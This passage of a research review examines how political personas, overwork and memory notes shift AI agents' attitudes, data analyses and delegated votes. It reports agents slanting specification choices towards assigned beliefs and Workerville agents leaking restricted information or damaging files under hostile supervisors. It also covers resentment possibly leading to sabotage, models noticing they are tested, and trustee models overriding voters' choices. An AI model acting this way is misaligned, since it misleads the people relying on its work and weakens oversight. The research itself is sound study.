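| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
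| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

The authoritarian-left persona worked on economic questions but failed on social ones. Across the seven models that responded to personas, 74 per cent of economic answers but only 48 per cent of social answers leaned in the direction the persona called for. Refusals can't explain the failure, since a search found refusal phrases in 0.04 per cent of the models' written explanations of their social answers. The researchers suggest that this combination of views may be rare in the training text, that safety training may suppress it, or that the questionnaire may define it oddly.

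Some of the explanations suggest that at least part of the failure may lie in the questionnaire. In the authoritarian-left role, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The Compass scores that answer as libertarian, although a believer in a one-party socialist state could give it too. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' positions on the libertarian-authoritarian axis follow cultural progressivism much more closely than they follow attitudes to state authority.

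The centrist persona mostly softened Gemma 3 27B's answers. It cut the share of economic statements on which the model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" from 61 to 21 per cent, but the share of answers pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent, and on social questions the libertarian share hardly changed. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept its lean when they told it to be a political independent. A softer answer helps in an essay, but an agent that has to accept or reject an application can still choose the same side.

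### Roles in tasks with agreed answers

*Navigating the digital spectrum* also gave the personas two classification jobs. In one, the models judged whether 13,320 posts were hate speech against a particular group, such as Muslims, women or white people. Political roles had a statistically detectable but modest effect. A model's average estimate of the probability that a post was hateful had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 across personas.

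In the other, the models decided whether each of 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of its subject. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles reduced accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, or about three extra mistakes in 30. The centrist role reduced it by less than 3 points. The mistakes did not all favour one political side, and a test of 30 topics is too small to show which ideology reduces accuracy most.

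So a large shift on a questionnaire does not imply an equally large shift in a job. But answers in these jobs could be marked right or wrong against labels, and a value-laden task leaves more discretion. Some experiments test such a task directly by assigning beliefs to agents that analyse contested data.

### Worker C

Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the study of perceived slant, ran an experiment with the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen to test whether an agent's politics would change without anyone assigning it political views. The experiment covered 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Hall's lab published the results in February 2026 in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*

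The prompt told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four that processed text. Its job was to summarise a technical document according to a strict set of criteria. The researchers varied four conditions:

- **The work.** In the light condition, the manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear, specific feedback. In the grinding condition, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds of revision and said only that it still didn't fully meet the criteria.
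- **The pay.** After the task, the model learned how the team's credits had been shared out. The shares were equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip, or tilted towards a system operated by a human.
- **The manager's tone.** The manager was either respectful and collaborative or curt and hierarchical.
- **The stakes.** Half the models heard nothing about consequences. The other half learned that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

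These options make 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Because the researchers tested every combination, they could compare all the grinding sessions with all the light ones, with the same mix of pay, tone and stakes in both groups.

Each model then rated its agreement with a survey's political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI. The models also wrote tweets and opinion articles about their experience.

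After grinding work, the models rated the system as less legitimate. Among the statements about legitimacy, their ratings changed most on "Society needs radical restructuring". Grinding work also made Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least progressive of the three models at baseline, more supportive of redistribution, unions, criticism of inequality and fair treatment of AI models by their developers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not show these wider effects. However, Claude had three runs and the other two models had one each, which makes a small effect easier to detect in Claude, so the models may differ less than these results suggest.

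In the tweets and articles, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the grinding condition from the light one. But pay and treatment had no large effect on the survey answers, which surprised the researchers. Even a coin flip that left some workers with less than others made no big difference.

The grinding condition has more rounds than the light one, but it also has worse feedback and some unfairness, since the work was adequate each time. It could therefore be a test of arbitrary management as easily as of overwork. Adding a group that goes through six rounds with a clear reason for each revision would help separate the two.

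### A small shift with a medium effect size

The average answers moved by about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or 0.12 to 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet Claude's ratings of legitimacy fell with a Cohen's d of −0.6, which Free Systems describes as a medium to large effect.

The two descriptions are compatible because repeated sessions with the same model give similar answers. If Claude's shift was at the top of the range, the standard deviation was only 0.30 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 points. In a human survey with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift would have a d of 0.2, which counts as small. A large d here shows that the work consistently affected the model's answers, but the model may not have become much more radical.

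If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means that an agent in a randomly chosen grinding session would give a lower legitimacy rating than one in a randomly chosen light session about 66 per cent of the time. If the type of work had no effect, this would happen 50 per cent of the time. Someone reading the answers from one session could not reliably tell which kind of work the agent had done.

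The researchers call their estimates conservative because half a dozen rejections is mild compared with what an agent might meet in long-running use. That is plausible, but they did not vary the number of rejections, so we don't know whether the effect grows in proportion to that number or levels off after, say, the third.

### Notes to later sessions

A language model normally starts each session without memory of earlier ones, so a shift caused by one unpleasant job should disappear when the session ends. Many agents get around this limit by saving notes, sometimes called skills files, for later sessions to read. These notes often record useful strategies.

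In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked models from the various conditions to write a short note for a future instance in a different setting. They then gave the notes to new sessions, all of which had light work. On average, sessions that received a note written after grinding work still showed a shift in attitudes.

The notes mostly described the work and rarely mentioned politics. One by Gemini 3 Pro included an instruction to its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". A company that searched its agents' notes for political terms would therefore find little, and would also have to look for grievances or compare the answers of agents with and without the notes.

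The note is added to the prompt and doesn't change the model itself, so deleting it should remove any effect it has. The wording of the request may have made the effect stronger, because it asked for the most important things the model had "noticed, learned, or realized". A request for tips on meeting the criteria might have produced a drier note and a smaller shift. Free Systems calls the follow-up preliminary.

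### Why rejection might evoke a political persona

The researchers suggest that the situation evokes a persona the model learned from human writing, that of someone who does thankless work and complains about it. They do not attribute real convictions to the models. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall describes the persona explanation as one of the team's hypotheses. Models train on Reddit discussions in which people complain about late-stage capitalism, and a dreary task might lead an agent to draw on them.

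Free Systems connects this idea to research by Anthropic. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns in pretraining to imitate a huge range of characters, because predicting what a person will write next requires some representation of that person's beliefs, aims and habits. Post-training then selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. When a user asks a question, the model predicts how the Assistant would reply, so anything that suggests what sort of character the Assistant is can change the reply.

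The best evidence for this account comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the model learns to write much the same code but does not become broadly harmful. According to Marks and colleagues, insecure code suggests a malicious programmer when nobody asked for it, but not when the programmer was just following instructions.

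They also cite studies of models' internal activity. When researchers artificially activate patterns that represent sarcasm or secrecy in pretraining text, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive. Another study found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's end of that direction. This finding is the closest to the Worker C experiment because the change happened during a conversation, without training.

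Marks and colleagues suggest that if the Assistant is a character who believes that people have mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to do menial labour, the model might portray it as resentful, and the resentment could lead to sabotage. They are unsure how completely the theory explains what AI assistants do.

The theory explains the effect of rejection better than it explains the other results. People on the internet complain about unfair pay and rude managers at least as readily as they complain about endless revisions. If the models were imitating such people, the coin flip and the curt manager should have made a clear difference too. Rejection may have had more effect because it filled five or six exchanges, while the news about pay came in a single message, but the experiment did not test whether the amount of text matters.

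A simpler explanation is that a series of negative messages makes a model more negative about whatever comes next. Graham and colleagues checked for something similar in their fine-tuning study by including everyday questions, such as whether jigsaws are relaxing. Asking the same questions after a grinding session would help test this explanation. If Worker C's answers became more negative about jigsaws as well as society, the shift would look less like a political persona.

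The models may also have recognised the experiment. Free Systems found clear signs in some of their writing that they knew they were being studied, and the hypothesis is easy to guess when a survey about inequality comes straight after unfair treatment. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models change their political answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. But a model only trying to confirm the hypothesis should have reacted to unequal pay, the most obvious cue for a complaint about inequality. Recognition may have enlarged or reduced the effect, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

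### From attitudes to conduct

Free Systems concludes that the work an agent does will affect its political leaning whenever a task leaves it some discretion, as with an insurance claim, a shortlist of job applicants or a budget. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it recorded survey answers, tweets and articles, and no model made decisions for anyone after its grinding work. The researchers say they plan to study the effect on actions.

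Hall made the same point to Gilson in June 2026. He said the team still wanted to connect the attitudes to behaviour, and suggested testing whether an agent's daily news summaries change. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning 'Marxists'. Stanford experiment shows why* describes the original experiment's results as "pending publication". By early December 2026, neither a follow-up on behaviour nor an independent replication seems to have appeared.

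The closest evidence about conduct comes from a study of safety. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2, 210 office tasks in which an agent could leak restricted information, damage files or do poor work. They kept each task the same and varied the supervisor's messages, the other agents' messages, and the agent's memory of past events. GPT-5.2 did something unsafe in 30 per cent of tasks when all three were neutral and in 75 per cent when the supervisor was hostile. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a hostile one raised the rate by an average of 43 percentage points across the six models.

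These effects are far larger than the shifts in Worker C's attitudes, but the hostile supervisor also asked the agent to skip approvals, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. Much of the increase may therefore be obedience. The Worker C experiment is consistent with this, since its curt manager made no improper requests and had little effect on attitudes, although the two studies measured different things. Testing a supervisor who was equally unpleasant but asked for nothing unsafe would help distinguish the effect of the treatment from that of the instructions.

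The memory condition is closer to the notes that Worker C left. Replacing memories that encouraged caution with adverse ones raised the rate of unsafe behaviour by 33.5 points. The adverse memories contained resentment and suspicion, but also precedents for acting first and asking later. Adding a supportive supervisor and careful colleagues to an adverse memory raised the rate by a further 14.5 points, and Luo and colleagues do not know why. Good working conditions therefore can't be relied on to offset what an agent has read in its notes.

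Other agents can also change what an agent says it would do. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), agents that received persuasive messages from other agents rated their beliefs as more important and pledged more money and time to them than agents in a control group did. Support for violent protest fell at first in both groups, then became slightly higher in the persuaded group after about ten turns. But a model gives up nothing when it promises money, so these pledges are still closer to survey answers than to behavior.

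*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gives an agent one short memory about its user, such as "The user works as a college professor", and records which publishers the agent cites when it answers a question. Professors in the United States are mostly Democrats, so this memory hints at the user's politics without stating them. Researchers could apply the same method to Hall's question by replacing the memory with a note from a grinding session and checking whether the agent's choice of sources changes.

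Even if Worker C's shift carried over to decisions, a small shift would matter only in close cases. Suppose the foundation's agent gave need 48 per cent of the weight and merit 52 per cent. The apprenticeships and the night shelter would win the last two places. If six unexplained rejections of its draft raised the weight on need to 51 per cent, the legal advice project would replace the apprenticeships. An agent that started at the board's weighting of 30 per cent for need could shift by the same three points without changing its shortlist.

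## Does an assigned belief change the results of an agent's data analysis?

Data analysis tests an agent's conduct more directly than a questionnaire does, because the analyst makes many choices and the result is a number that researchers can compare across analysts. In 2026, three research groups gave agents a belief, had them analyse data, and checked whether the results moved towards that belief. One group found that opposing beliefs produced opposing results. The other two found that a belief alone changed the results little, while telling agents to find support for a hypothesis changed them a lot.

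### One dataset and 1,253 estimates

Two of the three groups reused an experiment first run with people. Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke gave dozens of research teams the same data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other support. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed the work of 158 researchers in 71 of the teams. These teams' 1,253 estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

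The teams could disagree because the hypothesis can be tested in many ways. "Immigration" can mean the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or net arrivals in a year (the flow), and a country can be high on one and low on the other. A team must also decide whether to merge the survey questions into one index, which countries and years to include, and how to account for lasting differences between countries. A complete set of these choices is called a specification, and a competent researcher could defend many different specifications.

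Before the analysis began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Pro-immigration teams reported an average effect of +0.014, moderate teams −0.008 and anti-immigration teams −0.019, where a positive number means that support for social programmes rises with immigration. These averages are close together, but 11.9 per cent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams'. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and statistical skill, Borjas and Breznau put the gap in average effects at 0.085. Five design choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, accounted for 68 per cent of that gap.

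The organisers originally concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau reply that this analysis held the specifications constant. If researchers' views affect results through the choice of specification, comparing only teams that made the same choices will hide the effect.

The finding is still in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the pattern, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once those points are restored. Borjas and Breznau, in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, contest this and note that their original paper acknowledged its small sample, which had only nine teams classed as anti-immigration. Nobody assigned the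 researchers their views, so some other trait could explain both a team's politics and its methods. Experiments with agents avoid this problem because an experimenter can give the same model either belief.

### Opposite beliefs, opposite results

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the immigration question and three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each persona, producing 160 reports. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

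Each persona was one short paragraph in the system prompt. The anti-immigration paragraph described a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks the evidence generally shows that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration paragraph described someone with the opposite views. Both ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither contained a request for a particular result.

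An agent then worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, logged the results, and used everything it had seen to plan the next ten. After the tenth round it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. A second agent checked this analysis and fixed mistakes, and a third, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed or failed it. The main results cover the 137 reports that passed.

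On the immigration question, the anti-immigration agents tended to report negative effects and the pro-immigration agents positive ones. The average gap was 0.020, meaning that for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2 percentage points. Miao and colleagues put the corresponding gap between human teams at 0.028 and conclude that the agents reproduced 72 per cent of it. Agents with opposing personas also reached different results on the other three questions, and the immigration gap reappeared when the researchers switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

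The 72 per cent figure is a loose comparison. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they believed the hypothesis, but a researcher can favour immigration and still expect it to weaken support for welfare. They also treated the human estimates as percentage points, while another group working with the same data treats them as standard deviations.

Z statistics avoid the problem of units because each one is an estimate divided by its standard error (its margin of uncertainty). By convention, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant. The two groups of agents were much further apart on this measure than the human teams, with a gap of 5.7 compared with 0.6. A reader who looks mainly for significant results would notice this division most.

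To see how much of the gap depended on real patterns in the data, the researchers randomly reassigned the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. Sweden in 1996 might receive Japan's figures for 2016, for example, so any remaining link between immigration and welfare attitudes was accidental. The agents still reported results that favored their assigned beliefs, with a gap of 0.008. The choice of specification can therefore produce such results from noise, though the gap was two and a half times as wide with the original data.

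### How the gap opened

The agents logged every specification, so Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap developed, which nobody had been able to do with the human teams. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened from round to round as they explored different kinds of specification, and again at the end, when each agent chose a result closer to its assigned belief than its tenth-round average. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

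During exploration, the more an analytic choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it (a correlation of 0.72). For example, across the logged specifications, measuring immigration as a stock cut the odds of a positive result to about a ninth, and measuring it as a flow raised them about fivefold. The odds of using flows were roughly twice as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

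Two agents interpreted almost the same result differently in their notes. Simple models that pooled all the countries gave small negative effects. The anti-immigration agent described these as "consistently negative" and took them as evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to control for fixed differences between countries.

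That second response is sound statistical practice, and it did not obviously help the agent's side. Across all the specifications, controlling for fixed differences between countries made positive results somewhat less likely. The agent showed bias in this example by looking for a flaw after an unwelcome result, when its counterpart accepted the same result.

No prompt asked for a biased analysis, but the instructions for every round began by telling the agent to recall its perspective on the question. The personas also described scientists who trust their own judgement about which findings are credible. A belief mentioned only once in a long system prompt might have less effect.

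### What the reviewers saw

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86 per cent), with similar rates for the two sides. Miao and colleagues then had people with doctoral-level training in statistics judge 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers had to say whether the analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust its estimate. They did not know that an agent had written the reports or which belief it had. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 reports (78 per cent).

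These pass rates support the claim that an analysis can be slanted without being visibly wrong. They are weaker evidence that the analyses were good, because the AI and the human majority gave the same verdict on only 28 of the 40 reports (70 per cent). If the AI passed 86 per cent of reports and the human majority passed 78 per cent, they would agree about 70 per cent of the time by chance (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22), so the two reviews may have caught different flaws. The AI also gave its verdict after a repair stage, so the 86 per cent is not the pass rate of the agents' first attempts.

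The reviewers read a summary of one specification, with about as much detail as a published article gives. They did not see the other 99. A reader in that position can judge whether a choice is defensible but not whether the agent made it because of the result.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this problem. An ordinary p-value takes the analysis as given and asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The m-value (m for "multiverse") takes the data as given and asks how often a different defensible analysis would produce one. The formula is

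m = 2 × the smaller of L and H

where L is the share of defensible analyses whose result is as low as the reported one or lower, and H is the share whose result is as high or higher. Doubling the smaller share allows for extreme results in either direction, as a two-sided p-value does.

Suppose a consultant reports that rent caps reduce the number of rented homes, with a Z statistic of −3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003. The city then has agents run 200 defensible analyses of the same data, and only 4 of them give a Z of −3.0 or lower. L is 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02, H is close to 1, and m is 0.04. The consultant's result is statistically significant, but it is near the extreme of the results that defensible analyses produce. If 70 of the 200 analyses had given a Z that low, the p-value would be the same but m would be 0.70, and the city would have less reason to suspect that the result had been selected.

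A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap collects the comparison analyses. Agents with opposing personas, and others with none, explore the question and log every specification, and an AI reviewer removes the flawed ones. For immigration and welfare, this left 4,392 specifications and cost about $100. The middle 95 per cent had Z statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

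The researchers then computed m-values for 897 estimates from 42 of the human teams. If those estimates had been typical of the agents' specifications, about 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5 per cent did, as did 40 per cent of the statistically significant estimates. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

This result is also consistent with people using different methods from agents. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never tried, and an estimate from such a model could fall in the tail of the agents' estimates without any selection. An m-value measures how unusual an analysis is, and an unusual analysis may be the better one. The result also depends on whose analyses form the comparison set, but when the researchers rebuilt the set with Codex, 93 per cent of the human estimates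 stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold for m.

### A belief that barely moved the estimates

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested the same hypothesis with newer models and got a different result. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each agent 20 times with each of three prompts. The default prompt assigned no belief. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore wants tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

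Every agent first had to write a research plan without using the data, then carry it out as written. Each agent had to cover all six survey questions, report its estimates, and conclude that the hypothesis was supported, not supported, or not testable. Under the default prompt, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates in its 20 runs, and Codex produced 359.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that found support | Codex runs that found support |
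|---|---|---|
| No assigned belief | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to find support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The anti-immigration belief barely changed the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The small rise in verdicts of support could be due to chance, though 20 runs could easily miss a real effect of that size.

Alizadeh and colleagues report that the assigned belief changed the agents' methods. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler models, while Codex kept mostly the same countries and added controls. The two agents' changes did not resemble each other or the choices that separated anti-immigration human teams from neutral ones. But none of the changes in individual choices was statistically detectable, so some of them may be ordinary variation between runs.

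For one agent, Claude Code, the instruction to find support raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10 to 90 per cent. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were negative and significant rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Checking only the coefficients would therefore have missed most of the instruction's effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the default prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that four of the six outcomes must show a significant negative effect. Under the instruction to find support, 8 of 20 plans included such a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one found support.

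This explanation is incomplete, because 18 runs found support in total, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so. Under the default prompt, no run with a rule had found support. The instruction therefore seems to have made runs with a rule more likely to find support, as well as making rules less common. One run adopted a new test partway through and declared support because 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the expected direction.

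Claude Code reversed because it followed the prompt, so the reversal is weak evidence of the model's politics. The person who wrote the prompt got what they asked for, but the conclusion could mislead a third party who reads it without seeing the instruction.

### A third experiment, with the target fixed

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also compared beliefs with instructions. They asked agents whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that match their ideology more closely. The researchers specified in advance which quantity the agents should estimate. They ran four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with five personas: a neutral statistician, one who doubted the hypothesis, one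 already convinced of it, one told to search for supporting specifications, and one told to maximise the evidence by any means.

The doubting and convinced agents differed only modestly in how often they judged a hypothesis supported, and both groups' p-values were similar to the neutral agents'. The gap between the doubting agents and those told to maximise the evidence was 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The assigned beliefs were about whether a hypothesis was true and were not political, so the experiment bears on assigned beliefs in general.

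Review worked better here than in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. An AI auditor rejected 57 per cent of the runs in which agents were told to maximise the evidence, compared with 21 per cent of the doubters' runs. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor had the full transcript of each run, including the abandoned analyses, so it could see when an agent was searching for a result. The prompts also called for much cruder conduct than a one-paragraph belief is likely to produce.

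### Why the experiments disagree

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One belief with its opposite | One belief with none | Doubt with conviction |
| Planning | Revised nine times after seeing results | Fixed before any analysis | Left to the agent |
| Outcome | One estimate chosen from 100 | All estimates, and a verdict | Verdict and p-value for a fixed quantity |
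| Effect of belief alone | Large | None detected | Modest |
| Effect of an instruction to find support | Not tested | Large for Claude Code, small for Codex | Large |

Part of the disagreement arises because Miao and colleagues compared the results the agents chose, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared averages over everything the agents ran. Suppose two agents fit the same four models and get estimates of −0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.02. Both agents' estimates average zero, but if one agent reports the lowest and the other the highest, their reports differ by 0.04. However, the agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment also had to reach a verdict, which an assigned belief could have influenced, and the verdicts hardly changed either.

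The timing of the choices probably matters more. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents commit to a plan before seeing any results and told them not to tune the results. The agents in the first experiment made their first ten choices under similar conditions, and opposing beliefs produced almost no gap at that stage either. The gap appeared once the agents could see which specifications gave which answers. If timing is the explanation, the two experiments largely agree, and an assigned belief mainly affects how agents respond to results.

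Freedom to revise cannot be the full explanation, because the agents studied by Bertran and colleagues also had it and their beliefs had only a modest effect. Those agents did not have to fit 100 models and pick one, and they were not reminded of their belief every round. The personas also differed in strength. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a brief statement of belief with no belief, which should produce a smaller difference than comparing two opposing paragraphs.

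Other differences look less important. Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration, which removed two of the choices through which a belief could act. The review filter probably didn't create their gap, because the reviewer passed both sides at similar rates. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may be less affected by an assigned belief than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but nobody has tested the two generations under the same protocol. Running the stronger personas on the newer models, once with a fixed plan and once with ten rounds, would separate most of these explanations.

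### Agents with no assigned belief

Because the researchers assigned the beliefs, these results do not show how an agent's own leanings affect its analysis. The runs without an assigned belief matter most to an ordinary user, but the three studies provide the least information about those runs.

Miao and colleagues ran 20 neutral agents on the immigration question but pooled their specifications with those of the other agents. Of the pooled estimates, 71 per cent were negative, and the paper does not show whether the share was higher or lower among the neutral agents.

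The default runs of Alizadeh and colleagues are more informative, and they show no sign of a leftward lean. Most models' political answers lean left, so if that lean carried over to data analysis, the agents' estimates should be positive, like those of the pro-immigration teams. The agents' estimates averaged −0.008, between those of the neutral human teams (−0.001) and the anti-immigration ones (−0.013) in the same analysis. The agents found support for the hypothesis in 10 and 15 per cent of runs, close to the 11 per cent of human teams that did.

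However, this is weak evidence of neutrality. The prompt told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which gave them a conclusion to adopt. Nobody knows the true effect, and the human teams are a doubtful baseline because 31 of them were pro-immigration and only 9 were anti-immigration.

An agent's default choices can also lean one way without any belief causing them to. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses, with no persona. The agents disagreed because they made different defensible choices, of the same kinds that human analysts make, though over a narrower range. Written reviews from other agents hardly reduced the spread. The choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares explained 95 per cent of the variation in results on whether volume had grown. The Sonnet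 and Opus models consistently favoured particular measures.

A model that habitually measured immigration as a stock would tend to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, whatever political views it expressed on a questionnaire. The measure isn't political in itself, but someone who used that model for every study would get results that were consistently slanted in one direction.

The closest test of a model's own beliefs is *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026), which holds the data fixed and changes only what the data are about. Yang tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash without giving them personas. Yang first asked each model which of several propositions it found more likely, for instance that someone had manipulated the 2024 election in the United States or in Venezuela. In 1,800 separate runs, agents then analysed invented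 datasets that were identical except for their labels. In the election data, manipulation changed the margin by about 0.9 percentage points, and the agent had to decide whether the change exceeded 0.5 percentage points.

The agents more readily confirmed what they already thought likely. They concluded that there was manipulation most often when the data were labeled as Venezuelan, least often when they were labeled as American, and at a rate in between when the country was unnamed. The same pattern appeared when the data concerned a cancer risk from alcohol or from COVID-19 vaccination, and a Turkish attack on Cyprus or a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

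Some of this is reasonable. An analyst who knows something about two countries may rightly want stronger evidence of fraud in one than in the other. But a principal who asks what a dataset shows has not asked for the agent's prior opinion and may not know what it is. Yang also found signs that some agents did more than weigh evidence against background knowledge, most clearly in the medical task. These agents searched for longer or chose different specifications depending on the label. In the medical dataset, the exposure did cause cancer, but an agent could make the effect disappear by adjusting for doctor's visits and medication that came after the exposure.

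These are beliefs about facts, and the experiment does not measure a left–right lean, although vaccines and elections are politically charged. A more direct test of political lean would present the same dataset first as the effect of a higher minimum wage and then as the effect of a tax cut. Yang's results still show that beliefs nobody assigned to a model can change the analysis delegated to it. When Yang defined the target of the medical analysis more precisely and made it clearer which measurements came after the exposure, the differences between labels shrank, but some remained.

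## Do leanings change votes, selections and other decisions made for someone?

When an agent analyses data, someone still has to decide what to do about its estimate. In other delegated work, the agent makes the decision itself, such as how to vote, whom to shortlist or who gets a grant. Researchers have tested models on several such decisions, nearly always in simulation. Only some of these experiments measured a political lean. Others measured how much weight a model gives to need, a job offer or a party's name.

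### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish two ways of representing someone. A delegate votes as the person would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is in the person's interest, even if the person disagrees. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role to the electors of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his hard work.

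Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku act as both delegates and trustees. The models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents), each with a biography written by GPT-4o that included details such as job, income, family, religion and health. They voted on ten contested policies, including more immigration and universal healthcare, and on five questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Every proposal also appeared in an opposite wording, so a tendency to vote yes would produce contradictory votes.

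As a delegate, the model read the biography and predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it didn't vote directly. It scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would do if the policy passed and if it failed, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores for each outcome:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Here α is the weight on the short term, and the trustee votes yes if U is higher when the policy passes. A second version used six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

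One of the invented voters is Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored passage at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and failure at 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. If the short term carries 80 per cent of the weight, passage scores 58 and failure 70, so the trustee votes no. If the short term carries 20 per cent, passage scores 67 and failure 55, so the trustee votes yes.

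The researchers also recorded each model's default vote by asking it, without a biography, whether each policy would benefit society. These defaults were mostly liberal on the contested policies and almost always matched the experts on the other five.

### Whose votes changed

On contested policies, all four models voted in line with their own defaults more often as long-term trustees than as delegates. Agreement rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. It rose by 11 and 13 points for the two smaller models. The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched each model's default.

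| Voters | Model as delegate | Model as long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans' votes had the most room to change, but the change is still large. A Republican who asked one of these models to vote in her long-term interest would often have got a vote she would not have cast herself.

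Some of this shift may not be political lean. A state pension would help a poor person in bad health whatever she thinks of big government, so a trustee that votes for it may have judged her interests correctly. That could explain much of the shift among people on low incomes, and on policies that pay out money. It explains the shift on immigration less well. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent of the voters to 92 per cent. If the models had worked out each of the 100 people's interests separately, their votes would probably have varied more.

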